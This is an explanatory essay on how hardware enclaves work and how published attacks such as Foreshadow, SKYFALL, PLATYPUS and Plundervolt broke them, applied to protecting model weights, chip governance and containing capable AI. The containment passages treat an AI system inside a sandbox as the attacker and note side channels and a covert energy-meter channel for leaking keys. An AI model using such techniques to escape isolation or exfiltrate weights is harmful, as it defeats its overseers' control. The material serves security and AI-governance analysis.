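# What broken hardware enclaves teach about containing highly capable AI systems

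## What a hardware enclave promises and who it is meant to keep out

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a chip or server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. Processor makers sell enclaves mainly to customers who rent computers in a data center and do not want the provider to read their data. The best-known designs are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA builds a comparable feature into its AI chips. The industry calls the practice confidential computing. It is about ten years old, and researchers have been finding ways around its protections for most of that time.

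Those breaks matter for AI because three plans rely on the same kind of hardware. AI companies want to stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Some governance proposals would build functions into AI chips that report or limit how owners use the chips. And a developer might use hardware isolation to keep a highly capable AI system from reaching the rest of the computer. How much a break damages any of these plans depends on what the attacker had to possess or control beforehand.

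### Why data is exposed while a computer uses it

Encryption works well for data on a disk or crossing a network, where the data only has to be stored or carried. A processor has to calculate with the data, so an ordinary program keeps its working data unencrypted in memory, often along with its encryption keys.

On a rented server, the customer's program usually runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. The provider's hypervisor, the software that runs the server's virtual machines, can read and change all of that virtual machine's memory. Providers respond with background checks, access audits and similar controls. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that these controls restrain the staff but do not change the architecture.

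Homomorphic encryption, a mathematical technique for calculating on data that stays encrypted throughout, would remove the problem. However, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, rates it low on both speed and the amount of data it can handle. The paper adds that the technique cannot by itself show that the computer performed the right calculation. An enclave is a faster compromise, in which the processor works on readable data as usual and the hardware is designed to prevent anyone else from accessing it.

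### From isolation to the release of a secret

Under the Consortium's definition, an enclave must prevent outsiders from reading or altering data in use and from altering its code. Providing these protections, and convincing a remote customer that they are in place, takes a chain of mechanisms.

A hardware enclave promises isolation enforced by the processor, so that even the hypervisor cannot override it. SEV-SNP uses a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and the address that machine uses for it. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write there. Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor arranges the memory and could replace an encrypted page with an old copy or a different page without decrypting anything.

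**Memory encryption.** A server's main memory sits in separate modules outside the processor. An engine at the edge of the chip encrypts data on its way out and decrypts it on its way back in. In SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, and the hypervisor never receives it. Data inside the chip remains plain text, as Intel (2026) states of its own memory protections. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and attacks on the memory bus exploit this.

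**Measurement.** While the host loads the starting software, the security processor computes a fingerprint of it. For every page of memory it calculates

new fingerprint = SHA-384 (old fingerprint, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard function that turns any input into a short, practically unique value. Because each step includes the result of the one before, a single changed byte, or the same pages in a different order, gives a different final value. The measurement covers only the start. Programs that the virtual machine later reads from a disk or downloads do not appear in it, unless the measured software itself checks them.

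During manufacture, the vendor permanently sets secret values in the silicon. All of a chip's other security claims rest on these secrets and a hardware component, which together are called its root of trust. AMD's chips combine the secrets with their firmware version numbers to derive an attestation key, the secret key that signs reports about the chip's enclaves, and AMD issues a certificate for it. Because the key depends on the firmware version, a chip updated to fix a flaw signs with a new key, and customers can refuse the old one. This protection fails if someone learns the built-in secrets, because they can then derive the key for every version.

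Attestation gives a remote customer evidence of all this. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number, the measurement and the firmware versions. The customer checks the signature against the vendor's certificates and compares the measurement with the value it expected. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

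The customer hands over anything valuable only after the enclave's attestation report has been verified. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST with a co-author from Intel, describes this process for an encrypted AI model. A virtual machine protected by Intel TDX creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation request. A separate service, the key broker, compares the verified report with a policy, for instance that the machine must run an approved version of the model on current firmware. If the report meets the policy, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key so that only the holder of the private key can open it. The virtual machine then decrypts the model and runs it. The draft limits its assurance to a patched platform "under normal operation".

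This chain is why attackers prize the attestation key. Reading the memory of one enclave gives an attacker the data in that enclave, but copying the attestation key lets the attacker sign a report describing a flawless enclave while running an ordinary machine whose memory they can read. A key broker that correctly follows its policy will then send the model key to that machine. The vendor can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

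Even a genuine report identifies the chip without showing the customer who houses it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes adding signed statements of ownership. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar scheme that covers several vendors' chips. Sakurai considers an attacker who owns a machine, tampers with it in private and presents it to customers as one in a guarded data center.

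### A protected process or a protected virtual machine

Intel SGX protects part of a single program. The developer puts the sensitive part of the application in the enclave and leaves the rest outside, where it talks to the operating system. The customer then has to trust relatively little: the code inside the enclave, the processor and its firmware. But splitting an application is laborious, and large or memory-hungry programs run poorly. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, many developers turned to frameworks that place a whole application inside the enclave, which loses much of the advantage of trusting so little code.

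Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Existing software runs in it without changes, and most new development is likely to use this approach. However, the customer has to trust a complete operating system inside the boundary, and often some of the provider's code. ANSSI found that cloud providers typically supply the software that starts the virtual machine, and that no provider let customers check the full sequence from first instruction to running application. A dishonest administrator could use any unchecked step to insert their own code.

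Both designs require the customer to trust the vendor to build the chip honestly, guard its signing keys and write firmware without exploitable flaws. The customer's own code also has to be sound, because attestation identifies the software that started but doesn't check it for flaws. Neither design guarantees that the program keeps running, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

### Who is in the threat model

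A threat model specifies which attackers and which kinds of access a product is meant to resist. ANSSI distinguishes four attackers: another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator of the host, someone with physical access to the machine, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Enclaves are chiefly meant to keep out the malicious administrator. In a security review of TDX, Google (2023) described the benefit as an assurance that Google itself cannot reach a customer's private information, even with full control of the hypervisor and the host's other software.

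That assurance concerns software attacks. For physical attacks, Intel's paper describes the protection of confidentiality as only "partial". It covers someone who sees the encrypted memory once, such as a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not someone who watches it change. There is no protection against a physical attacker who replays old memory contents. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used an interposer, a small circuit placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also described them as out of scope and ruled out mitigations.

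Buyers could easily have expected more protection against physical attacks than vendors promise. The Consortium says confidential computing should address "basic physical attacks", including monitoring the memory bus, and excludes only long or invasive work such as scraping a chip open. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of the US research organization's security guide for AI systems, repeats a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the vendors' own statements contradict. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects to vendors excluding physical attacks at all, because he thinks physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand.

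The objection has force because, in a typical cloud, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns and holds the hardware. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that SEV-SNP requires the customer to distrust this company as the hypervisor's operator but trust it as the hardware's keeper. That is workable if the customer is worried about a hacked hypervisor or a rogue administrator working remotely, but not if the worry is the company itself or a state that can send a technician into the building. ANSSI accordingly advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider to change providers or use their own guarded hardware. The Consortium says it aims to make attacks economically unattractive, and it accepts that nation states and some academic laboratories may weigh the costs differently.

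### How attacks get past the isolation

Many attacks on enclaves use side channels instead of breaking the encryption. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals information about a computation. For example, programs on the same processor share its caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data, and one program can observe another's activity there. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts to a language model in a TDX virtual machine word for word by tracking which parts of the cache the model's text-processing step used. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes side channels too, although the company has closed some of them.

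*Transient execution.* To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work may already have changed what the cache holds. A transient execution attack, such as Spectre, makes that discarded work depend on secret data and then recovers the secret from the traces, usually by timing later memory accesses. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the data is unencrypted inside the chip. The attacker needs to run code on the same processor but does not need physical access to the machine.

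Power analysis works because a chip draws slightly different amounts of electricity for different operations, so a record of its power use can reveal what it computed. The Consortium gives a simplified example from elliptic curve cryptography, in which a program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number *n*. The program goes through *n* bit by bit, doubling for each 0 and doubling then adding for each 1. If additions and doublings look different in the power record, an observer can read *n* from it. The total running time also leaks some information about *n*, since each 1 takes longer than a 0. A programmer can remove both signals in this example by adding a dummy addition for each 0, but real programs leak in less obvious places. Power analysis often requires equipment at the machine, though some processors have reported their own power use to software.

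In *fault injection*, the attacker makes the chip err. Circuits compute reliably only within certain limits of voltage, timing and temperature, and a brief disturbance can produce a wrong result or cause the chip to skip a step. Most errors just crash the machine, but one at the right moment can make the chip accept software it should have rejected, or distort an encryption so that the faulty output reveals the key. An attacker with physical access to the machine can disturb the power supply directly. On some processors, an administrator could cause faults from software, through controls intended for managing voltage.

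### Which attacker each AI use has to face

Vendors designed enclaves for a purpose close to protecting model weights, as the NIST example shows. The threat model covers a thief who breaks into the host's software over the network. It also covers an insider with administrator rights, but not one who has physical access to the server.

An on-chip governance mechanism is a function built into an AI chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. It has to withstand a much better placed opponent, the chip's owner, who may want to falsify the reports or lift the limits and has the hardware on the premises for years. Sakurai's attacker is in the same position, though Sakurai's subject is cloud security in general. The proposed remedy of proving who houses the machine does not work here, because the party under suspicion is the one housing it.

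An enclave protects the program inside it, but containing an AI system means protecting everything outside from that system. Attestation can confirm which AI system started, but not how it will behave. An enclave's encryption would also hide the system's memory from the staff who want to monitor it. Containment depends instead on the hardware's isolation between programs, and the attacker, in this case the AI system, is already running code on the processor.

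| AI use | Attacker | What the hardware has to prevent | Access the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | A thief or an insider | Copying the weights | For a thief, a network connection or a foothold in the host's software; for an insider, administrator rights and perhaps entry to the data center |
| Chip governance | The chip's owner | False reports and evasion of limits | Lasting physical possession of the chip and control of all the software around it |
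| Containment | The program running inside | Reading or changing anything outside its own region | Its own code on the processor and whatever inputs and outputs the operator allows, with no physical access |

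## Spectre and Foreshadow: reading enclaves through speculative execution

Transient execution attacks need only code running on the right processor, so a remote thief who has broken into a server's software can attempt them. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly used these attacks to read data inside Intel's and AMD's enclaves. They also used one of them, Foreshadow, to copy the keys that sign attestation reports.

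### Why discarded work leaves traces

Processors run ahead because main memory is slow. A value that is not in a cache can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive, and the program's next step may depend on it. The processor therefore saves a checkpoint and continues along the predicted path, returning to the checkpoint if the prediction was wrong. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls running past undecided branches the most important optimization in such processors, which include essentially all fast ones.

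Going back to the checkpoint restores everything the program is supposed to be able to read, but not the contents of the cache. Before 2018, people usually assumed that wrong predictions had no security implications, since the processor undid their results.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this assumption was false. In one of its examples, a program checks that a number supplied from outside falls within the length of a list before looking up that entry. After a run of valid numbers, the processor predicts that the next one will pass too. If the next number is too large, the processor may read a byte past the end of the list before the check has finished, and use that byte to decide which other memory location to load. It then discards both steps, but the location it loaded remains faster to read than the others. Each of the byte's 256 possible values leads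 to a different location, so finding the fast one reveals the byte.

The program in this example has no bug in the ordinary sense, because its check is correct. In another variant, usually called Spectre v2, the attacker influences the processor's predictions about where a jump will lead, so that the victim briefly runs instructions it would otherwise never reach. Kocher and colleagues read the entire memory of a test program, and a JavaScript program they wrote could read data from the browser running it. They confirmed the problem on processors from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. They thought that patches could help in some cases, but that a sound solution would require new processor designs and a common understanding of what a processor may leak. *SoK* (2021), a study of software defenses against Spectre, concentrates on cryptography and the isolation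 of untrusted code, two uses where the leaks do particular harm. Enclaves depend on cryptography, and containing an AI system would depend on isolating untrusted code.

### Foreshadow and the attestation key

At first SGX seemed to resist these attacks. Meltdown, a related flaw disclosed together with Spectre, let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory on Intel processors, because the chip passed forbidden data to instructions running ahead before it blocked the access. Meltdown failed against enclaves because the processor returns a dummy value when an outside program tries to read enclave memory, so the instructions running ahead received no secret data. Spectre could work against an enclave, but only if the enclave's own code contained a suitable sequence of instructions, which a careful developer could remove.

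*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) found a way past the dummy value. A processor has to translate every address a program uses into a physical location in memory. When this translation failed on the affected Intel chips, the processor still used the unfinished result to look in its innermost cache (L1), which holds enclave data unencrypted, and passed anything it found there to the instructions running ahead. The rule about dummy values applied only after a successful translation, so it never took effect. Intel named the flaw L1 Terminal Fault.

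The basic attack ran from an ordinary user account, so another customer on the same server could in principle carry it out. It could read only data already in that cache, but an attacker with administrator rights could load the rest of the enclave's memory into the cache and read that too, even if the enclave never ran. Neither version required a flaw in the victim's code. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019), by the same researchers, contrasts this result with Intel's documentation, which had stated that "enclave memory cannot be read or written from outside the enclave".

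The attack endangered SGX itself as well as customers' data, because Intel had built parts of SGX as enclaves, including the one that holds the machine's attestation key and signs its reports. The researchers extracted a sealing key, which an enclave uses to encrypt data it stores outside itself, from Intel's enclaves and used it to decrypt the stored attestation key. With the attestation key, they convinced a remote party that code running outside SGX, under their full control, was a genuine enclave. An attacker could also use sealing keys to alter an enclave's stored data without the enclave detecting the change.

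To protect privacy, an SGX signature proved that some genuine Intel processor had produced a report without revealing which one. This made the theft of an attestation key much worse. A remote customer could not distinguish reports signed with the stolen key from legitimate ones, so a single key could serve any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it. Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that one leaked key endangered trust in the entire SGX ecosystem, and the harm extended to customers whose own servers no one had attacked.

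Van Bulck and colleagues also thought that victims were unlikely to detect the attack, because it leaves no traces in typical logs and an attacker with administrator rights can edit the logs anyway. This seriously weakens revocation as a remedy, because revocation depends on someone learning of the attack, and a thief would not report it. Intel learned of Foreshadow because two groups of academics reported it independently, on January 3 and January 23, 2018, and had until August to prepare.

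While investigating, Intel found two related flaws that could let one virtual machine read data belonging to another, or to the hypervisor. The existing patches for Spectre and Meltdown did not help. The repairs changed operating systems, hypervisors and microcode, the updatable instructions that control a processor's internal operation. For SGX, the new microcode cleared the innermost cache when the processor left an enclave. Intel then replaced the keys through a procedure it calls TCB recovery, in which a patched processor derives new keys, as on AMD's chips. The TCB, or "trusted computing base", is the set of components an enclave's security depends on. Intel's attestation service marks reports from unpatched machines as out of date, but customers must reject those reports themselves. Intel's later processors removed the flaw in hardware.

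Two years later researchers extracted SGX attestation keys again, with an attack called SGAxe. It exploited CacheOut, a flaw that let data pushed out of the innermost cache leak from another buffer on the chip. According to The Hacker News (2020), Intel had already distributed microcode for CacheOut, and after SGAxe it announced another TCB recovery, which would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys. The researchers concluded that SGX could no longer protect copyrighted media on a user's own computer.

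### From ÆPIC Leak to SKYFALL

| Attack | Disclosed | Products | Access the attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Intel processors with SGX | A user account; administrator rights to read a whole enclave | Microcode, system software, new keys |
| ÆPIC Leak | August 2022 | Intel Ice Lake and Alder Lake generations | Administrator rights | Microcode and changes to SGX software |
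| Downfall | August 2023 | Intel processors from Skylake to Ice Lake and Tiger Lake | Code on the same processor core | Microcode |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | July 2025 | AMD processors, with Zen 5 added in 2026 | Code on the same machine, with low privileges | Microcode or firmware, and system software |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Software that generates code as it runs, on several makers' processors | The ability to supply code to that software | Changes to Linux and to Oracle's software |
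| SKYFALL | November 2026 | AMD processors, including EPYC servers with SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Microcode and platform firmware |

ÆPIC Leak had results similar to those of transient execution attacks, but it exploited an architectural flaw, meaning that the chip's official behavior was wrong. Pietro Borrello and colleagues found that when an administrator read certain undefined locations in a processor's interrupt controller, the chip returned leftover data from a buffer between its caches, sometimes including enclave data. This data came back as the normal result of a completed instruction, so the attacker did not have to time anything or rely on a wrong prediction. The researchers extracted SGX attestation keys within seconds. A flaw like this is closer to an ordinary programming mistake, such as failing to clear memory before reusing it, and a designer can remove it without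 slowing the processor down much.

Downfall again exploited speculative execution. Intel processors have an instruction that gathers values from scattered places in memory in one operation, which is useful for heavy numerical work. Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, discovered that this instruction could pass stale data from an internal buffer to instructions running speculatively. The data could belong to another program, another virtual machine or an SGX enclave. Processors with the flaw had been on sale since 2015, about eight years.

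AMD's processors were not vulnerable to Foreshadow, but in July 2025 AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks. These flaws arise when the processor expects a memory read to finish sooner than it does and briefly lets other instructions proceed with invalid data. An attacker can measure how that data affects the time those instructions take. AMD first said that its newest design, Zen 5, was not vulnerable to the two main variants. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD corrected this in November 2026 and disclosed a third variant. Neither AMD nor Google reported any exploitation in its bulletins. Still, for over a year, a customer who had bought Zen 5 servers to avoid these flaws would have been relying on a mistaken statement.

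Branch Target Reuse is a new form of Spectre v2 that affects programs that generate machine code as they run, such as web browsers. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the security research group VUSec, reports that a processor may keep its prediction of where a jump leads after the program has deleted the code at that location. If the program then puts new code there, the processor can start running it from the wrong point, possibly past an instruction meant to make it safe. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, lists Intel, AMD and Arm processors as affected.

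The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on recent Intel processors with all enabled protections in place. The attack leaked 8 bytes per second and recovered the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. At that rate, copying 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about 400 years, but copying a 32-byte encryption key would take four seconds once the attacker had located it. A leak this slow is therefore of little use for stealing weights directly, but it is enough if the weights are stored encrypted and the key is in memory.

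VUSec also examined GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages. Its sandbox for untrusted code has specific defenses against Spectre. The researchers could in principle skip the protective step, but other activity in GraalVM erased the stale predictions before the researchers could use them. They do not consider this obstacle fundamental. This case is close to AI containment because the attacker is the program inside the sandbox.

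*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, applies the Transient Scheduler Attacks to confidential virtual machines. AMD's innermost cache can hold an item in any of several places, and to save time the processor predicts which one from a short code computed from the item's address. Different addresses can share a code. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these codes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, so a read by the attacker's program can briefly pick up data that the program has no legitimate way to address.

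The team recovered a disk-encryption key and the saved contents of the registers (the processor's working storage) from an SEV-SNP virtual machine. It also recovered decrypted microcode updates and memory belonging to System Management Mode, a part of the firmware that the operating system cannot normally read. The attack on virtual machines required control of the hypervisor. That is a great deal of access for an ordinary attacker, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect virtual machines even from someone who controls the hypervisor.

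The test made stealing the disk key easier than it would be in practice. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers modified the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real host could not do this without altering the measured software. The team says a hypervisor could instead use an existing technique to advance the virtual machine in small steps until the key appeared. This seems plausible, but the test did not demonstrate it. The attack also does not let the host change the virtual machine's memory, unlike *Mior* (2026), an attack on SEV-SNP's startup made public the same week.

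AMD listed microcode for SKYFALL dated August 12, 2026, three months before the disclosure. It planned to give server makers platform firmware in November and to fix embedded chips later. Customers have to get the update from their server's maker, so they could not have been protected before AMD's dates.

### What the vendors promise, and what the patches cost

Intel's guidance for SGX leaves side channels to developers, who should write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP also excludes side channels. But neither company has applied the exclusion to every transient execution attack. Careful programming cannot protect an enclave from Foreshadow, because the processor leaks data regardless of what the enclave's code does, and Intel treated that as a flaw in its product. AMD did the same with SKYFALL. In practice, both vendors fix cases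 where the chip itself delivers protected data to the wrong program, and mostly leave developers to deal with what a program reveals through its own behavior.

Branch Target Reuse falls between the two. VUSec reports that the hardware vendors acknowledged the findings but said software should use the commands processors already have for clearing old predictions. The Linux developers then made the kernel clear the predictions on every core when it reuses the relevant memory. This division of labor is reasonable on an ordinary server but works less well for enclaves, because a malicious operator controls the hypervisor and can leave such protections out. An enclave's customer can count only on fixes that the processor enforces or that the customer's own software applies inside the enclave, and needs attestation to confirm that the processor's fixes are in place.

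Most of these fixes slow the processor, because they make it wait, clear stored data or stop sharing a component. Intel estimated that its Downfall patch could slow some workloads by up to 50 percent, though it would have little effect on programs that rarely use the gather instruction. For Foreshadow, the most cautious customers also had to turn off hyper-threading, a feature that runs two streams of instructions on one core at once. Both streams share the innermost cache, so clearing it when an enclave exits does not protect data while the enclave is running. Intel began to include in its attestation reports whether hyper-threading was on, which let customers refuse machines that had it on.

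AMD says its mitigation for the Transient Scheduler Attacks may affect performance and that administrators should weigh the risk for their own workloads. This advice suits a company running its own programs on its own servers, but the operator of a rented enclave can avoid the performance loss by leaving the customer at risk. Even a willing operator cannot always complete the repair alone. The Hacker News reports that Google had protected its AMD servers against attacks between virtual machines, but customers still had to patch their own operating systems and then stop and restart each machine, because a reboot was not enough.

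### Repaired bugs or a permanent weakness

Good evidence supports the view that each of these attacks exploited a bug that has since been fixed. The Foreshadow paper describes "a microarchitectural implementation bug" that leaves the design of SGX intact, a passage that Anjuna, which sells enclave software, quoted as a silver lining. AMD's processors also used speculative execution, but Foreshadow did not affect them, so processors could gain speed this way without the flaw. Later designs can also remove weaknesses that patches only mitigate. In 2025 ETH Zurich researchers disclosed VMScape, a Spectre v2 attack. According to Root's *Virtual-machine escape* (2025), it allowed someone with access to a single virtual machine to steal data from the server hosting it. The attack worked on AMD processors up to Zen 5. The forthcoming Zen 6 separates the predictions of different programs and virtual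 machines in hardware and is not vulnerable, according to 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026), a Chinese technology news report based on a Linux patch.

The reach of this argument depends on the type of flaw. In Foreshadow and Downfall, the processor passed along data that the running program was not permitted to read. A chip that checks permission before passing data on avoids this problem, and the check need not slow the chip much. In Spectre, the victim's own code reads data it is permitted to read, but at the wrong moment, so there is no violation for the processor to catch. Designers can restrict who influences the predictions, as AMD has done in Zen 6, but some version of Spectre is likely to remain possible as long as processors make predictions and their mispredictions leave traces. Eliminating it would mean giving up much of the speed that prediction provides.

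The record of the patches is another reason not to treat the matter as closed. SGAxe followed the repairs for Foreshadow, and SKYFALL exploited gaps in the fixes for the Transient Scheduler Attacks. In August 2026, Bada reported in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* that two MIT researchers had found a gap between the moment a processor clears its predictions and the moment it next uses them. In one Linux defense for AMD chips, the gap was two instructions long. On a Zen 2 processor with that defense switched on, the researchers found and read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, taking 18 minutes on average, according to 快科技's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026). Linux has since closed the gap, AMD has issued fixes, and Intel paid the researchers a bounty.

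Both claims are therefore partly right. Vendors have repaired most of the individual flaws, and a fully patched server is much harder to attack than an unpatched one. But a developer who plans to keep model weights in enclaves for several years should expect at least one more break of this kind in that time, probably in processors already installed. Issuing new attestation keys after a patch can restore trust in future reports, but it can't recover weights that someone copied before the patch.

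## PLATYPUS and Plundervolt: power measurement and voltage faults from software

Transient execution attacks always worked from software, but power analysis and fault injection started in laboratories, with instruments attached to the chip. David Oswald, who worked on both of the main attacks in this section, said in a University of Birmingham announcement that power side channels had previously mattered only for small devices such as payment cards. From 2019 onward, researchers used Intel's power management features to carry out power analysis and fault injection on ordinary Intel processors without touching the machine.

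### How averaging reveals a key

A chip's power use depends on its data mainly because switching bits between 0 and 1 takes energy. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to use this dependence to find secret keys. In an announcement the year before, Kocher (1998) reported trying the attacks on a large number of smartcards and finding all of them vulnerable.

A few bits change the chip's power use very little compared with everything else it is doing. The attacker therefore records power use during many encryptions that use the same key on different data, and works out the key one small piece at a time. A byte of the key has 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates what the chip would have handled at a certain step if that value were correct, and which recordings should then show slightly higher power use. Those recordings are a little higher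 on average if the guess is right, but a wrong guess sorts the recordings more or less at random, so the averages come out about the same.

Averaging works because the noise is unrelated to the key. It pushes some recordings up and others down, so most of it cancels. The remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so a hundred times as many recordings cut it to a tenth, while the effect of the key stays the same size. Guessing one byte at a time means that a 16-byte key for AES, the most widely used cipher, takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. According to *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis* (1999), as few as 1,000 encryptions were enough to recover a key for DES, an older cipher.

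The method seemed to require a probe because the differences are so brief. Even on small microcontrollers, researchers used oscilloscopes that took billions of samples per second. Intel's processors could report their own energy use to software, but far more slowly. One researcher who tried to recover RSA keys from these reports concluded that they updated too rarely.

### PLATYPUS and the processor's energy meter

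In *PLATYPUS*, made public in November 2020, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues showed that the processor's slow power readings were enough for an attack. A mechanism called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) uses these readings to keep the processor within its power and heat limits. On Linux, any user account could read them. The figure for the whole processor changed about once a millisecond, or once every few million clock cycles. A single AES encryption takes at most a few hundred cycles and usually did not register.

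An attacker with an ordinary account could get around this by making an enclave encrypt the same known data millions of times for each usable reading. With two million such readings, the researchers recovered an AES key from an SGX enclave in 26 hours. Under more realistic conditions, 16 million readings over 277 hours gave them 12 of the key's 16 bytes, and they could find the rest by trying every combination. By the paper's figures, the enclave encrypted more than 500 terabytes even in the faster test. Few services would do that for a stranger, and Lipp and colleagues acknowledge that how practical the attack is depends on the target.

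The attack is much easier for someone who controls the operating system, an attacker SGX's threat model includes. The operating system can interrupt an enclave so often that it keeps repeating one instruction, so the attacker can take as many readings of that instruction as needed. The researchers recovered an RSA private key this way in 100 minutes. However, they used a 512-bit test key, much shorter than the 2,048 bits common in practice, and a version of the software that processed the key one bit at a time.

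They also tested the dummy-operation defense described earlier, and could still tell the real operation from the dummy in the readings. The defense makes the number of steps equal, which stops an attacker from learning the secret by counting them, but the real and dummy operations still use different amounts of energy.

In another experiment, two programs on different cores communicated through the energy readings. The sender ran a heavy workload to signal a 1 and idled to signal a 0. This channel carried 18.7 bits per second, so a program with no network access could pass a 256-bit key to a cooperating program on the same machine in about 14 seconds.

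Intel had a year to prepare its response. An update to Linux stopped ordinary accounts from reading the meter, but an attacker who controls the operating system can ignore that restriction, so Intel also changed the microcode. According to eeNews Europe's *Tool attacks Intel chips via power meter*, a processor with SGX switched on now reports an estimate from a model instead of its actual measurements. The estimate is meant to be the same for a given instruction whatever data it handles.

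Lipp and colleagues could still find where the operating system's kernel was in memory on a processor with the microcode update. Intel had said the update would not prevent this. AMD's processors have a similar power meter with separate readings for each core. They used it to tell instructions apart and thought an attack on SEV-SNP might be possible, but they did not carry one out.

### Plundervolt and the faulty multiplication

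In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues had already used power management to attack SGX in December 2019, by causing errors rather than measuring power. A processor's power use is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10 percent saves about 19 percent of the power. Each frequency needs a certain minimum voltage, and the processor normally adjusts the two together. But Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control that let system software lower the voltage without changing the frequency.

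If the voltage is slightly too low, a signal may not get through a long circuit before the next clock tick, and the processor records a wrong result. The researchers could not make simple additions fail, but multiplications and the processor's built-in AES instructions sometimes did, while the rest of the system kept running. SGX's memory protection did not catch these errors because it detects changes to data in the memory modules, and here the result was wrong before it left the processor. The attacker needed administrator rights but no physical access.

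RSA shows how much a single error can reveal. An RSA key is based on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product *n* is public. Anyone who learns one of the primes can calculate the private key. Software usually speeds up signing about fourfold by doing the calculation in two halves, one using remainders after division by *p* and the other using remainders after division by *q*, and then combining them. If an error spoils only the *p* half, the faulty signature still has the correct remainder after division by *q*. The difference between the correct and faulty signatures is then a multiple of *q* but not of *p*, so

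*q* = greatest common divisor of (correct signature − faulty signature) and *n*

Suppose *p* is 5 and *q* is 11, so *n* is 55, and the correct signature is 38 and the faulty one 16. Both signatures leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 11, but their remainders differ when divided by 5. Their difference is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 55 is 11, which is *q*. A computer can do the same with full-sized numbers almost instantly. A variant doesn't need the correct signature, because the attacker can use the public key to compare the faulty one with the original message.

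Plundervolt recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from an SGX enclave using one faulty result. Earlier attempts had corrupted both halves of the RSA calculation and revealed nothing. Recovering an AES key took a couple of minutes and required a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data. Software can protect RSA with little extra computation by checking each signature before releasing it, and some libraries already did. Checking AES by decrypting every result would double the running time.

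Plundervolt's faults also threatened code outside cryptography. Programs use multiplication to work out where an item in a list is stored, and a wrong result can make a bug-free enclave access memory that the attacker controls. The researchers demonstrated this with an example enclave. They also caused errors in the instructions SGX uses to derive keys and authenticate reports. These errors only made attestation fail, but the researchers left open whether the wrong keys could reveal something about the secrets built into the chip.

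Plundervolt's evidence comes from laptop and desktop processors. The one server processor it tested, an older model without SGX, did not respond to the voltage control.

Intel released an update to the computer's startup firmware that switched off the voltage control, and new microcode that made attestation show whether it was off. Intel also planned to issue new keys and have its attestation service warn customers about machines that still had the control on. The Hacker News (2019) described the fix as locking the voltage to its default settings. Owners who had lowered the voltage to save power or reduce heat lost that option if they installed the update and kept the control off. Murdock and colleagues note that even a small reduction saves a significant amount of power, which matters for laptops, gaming computers and data centers.

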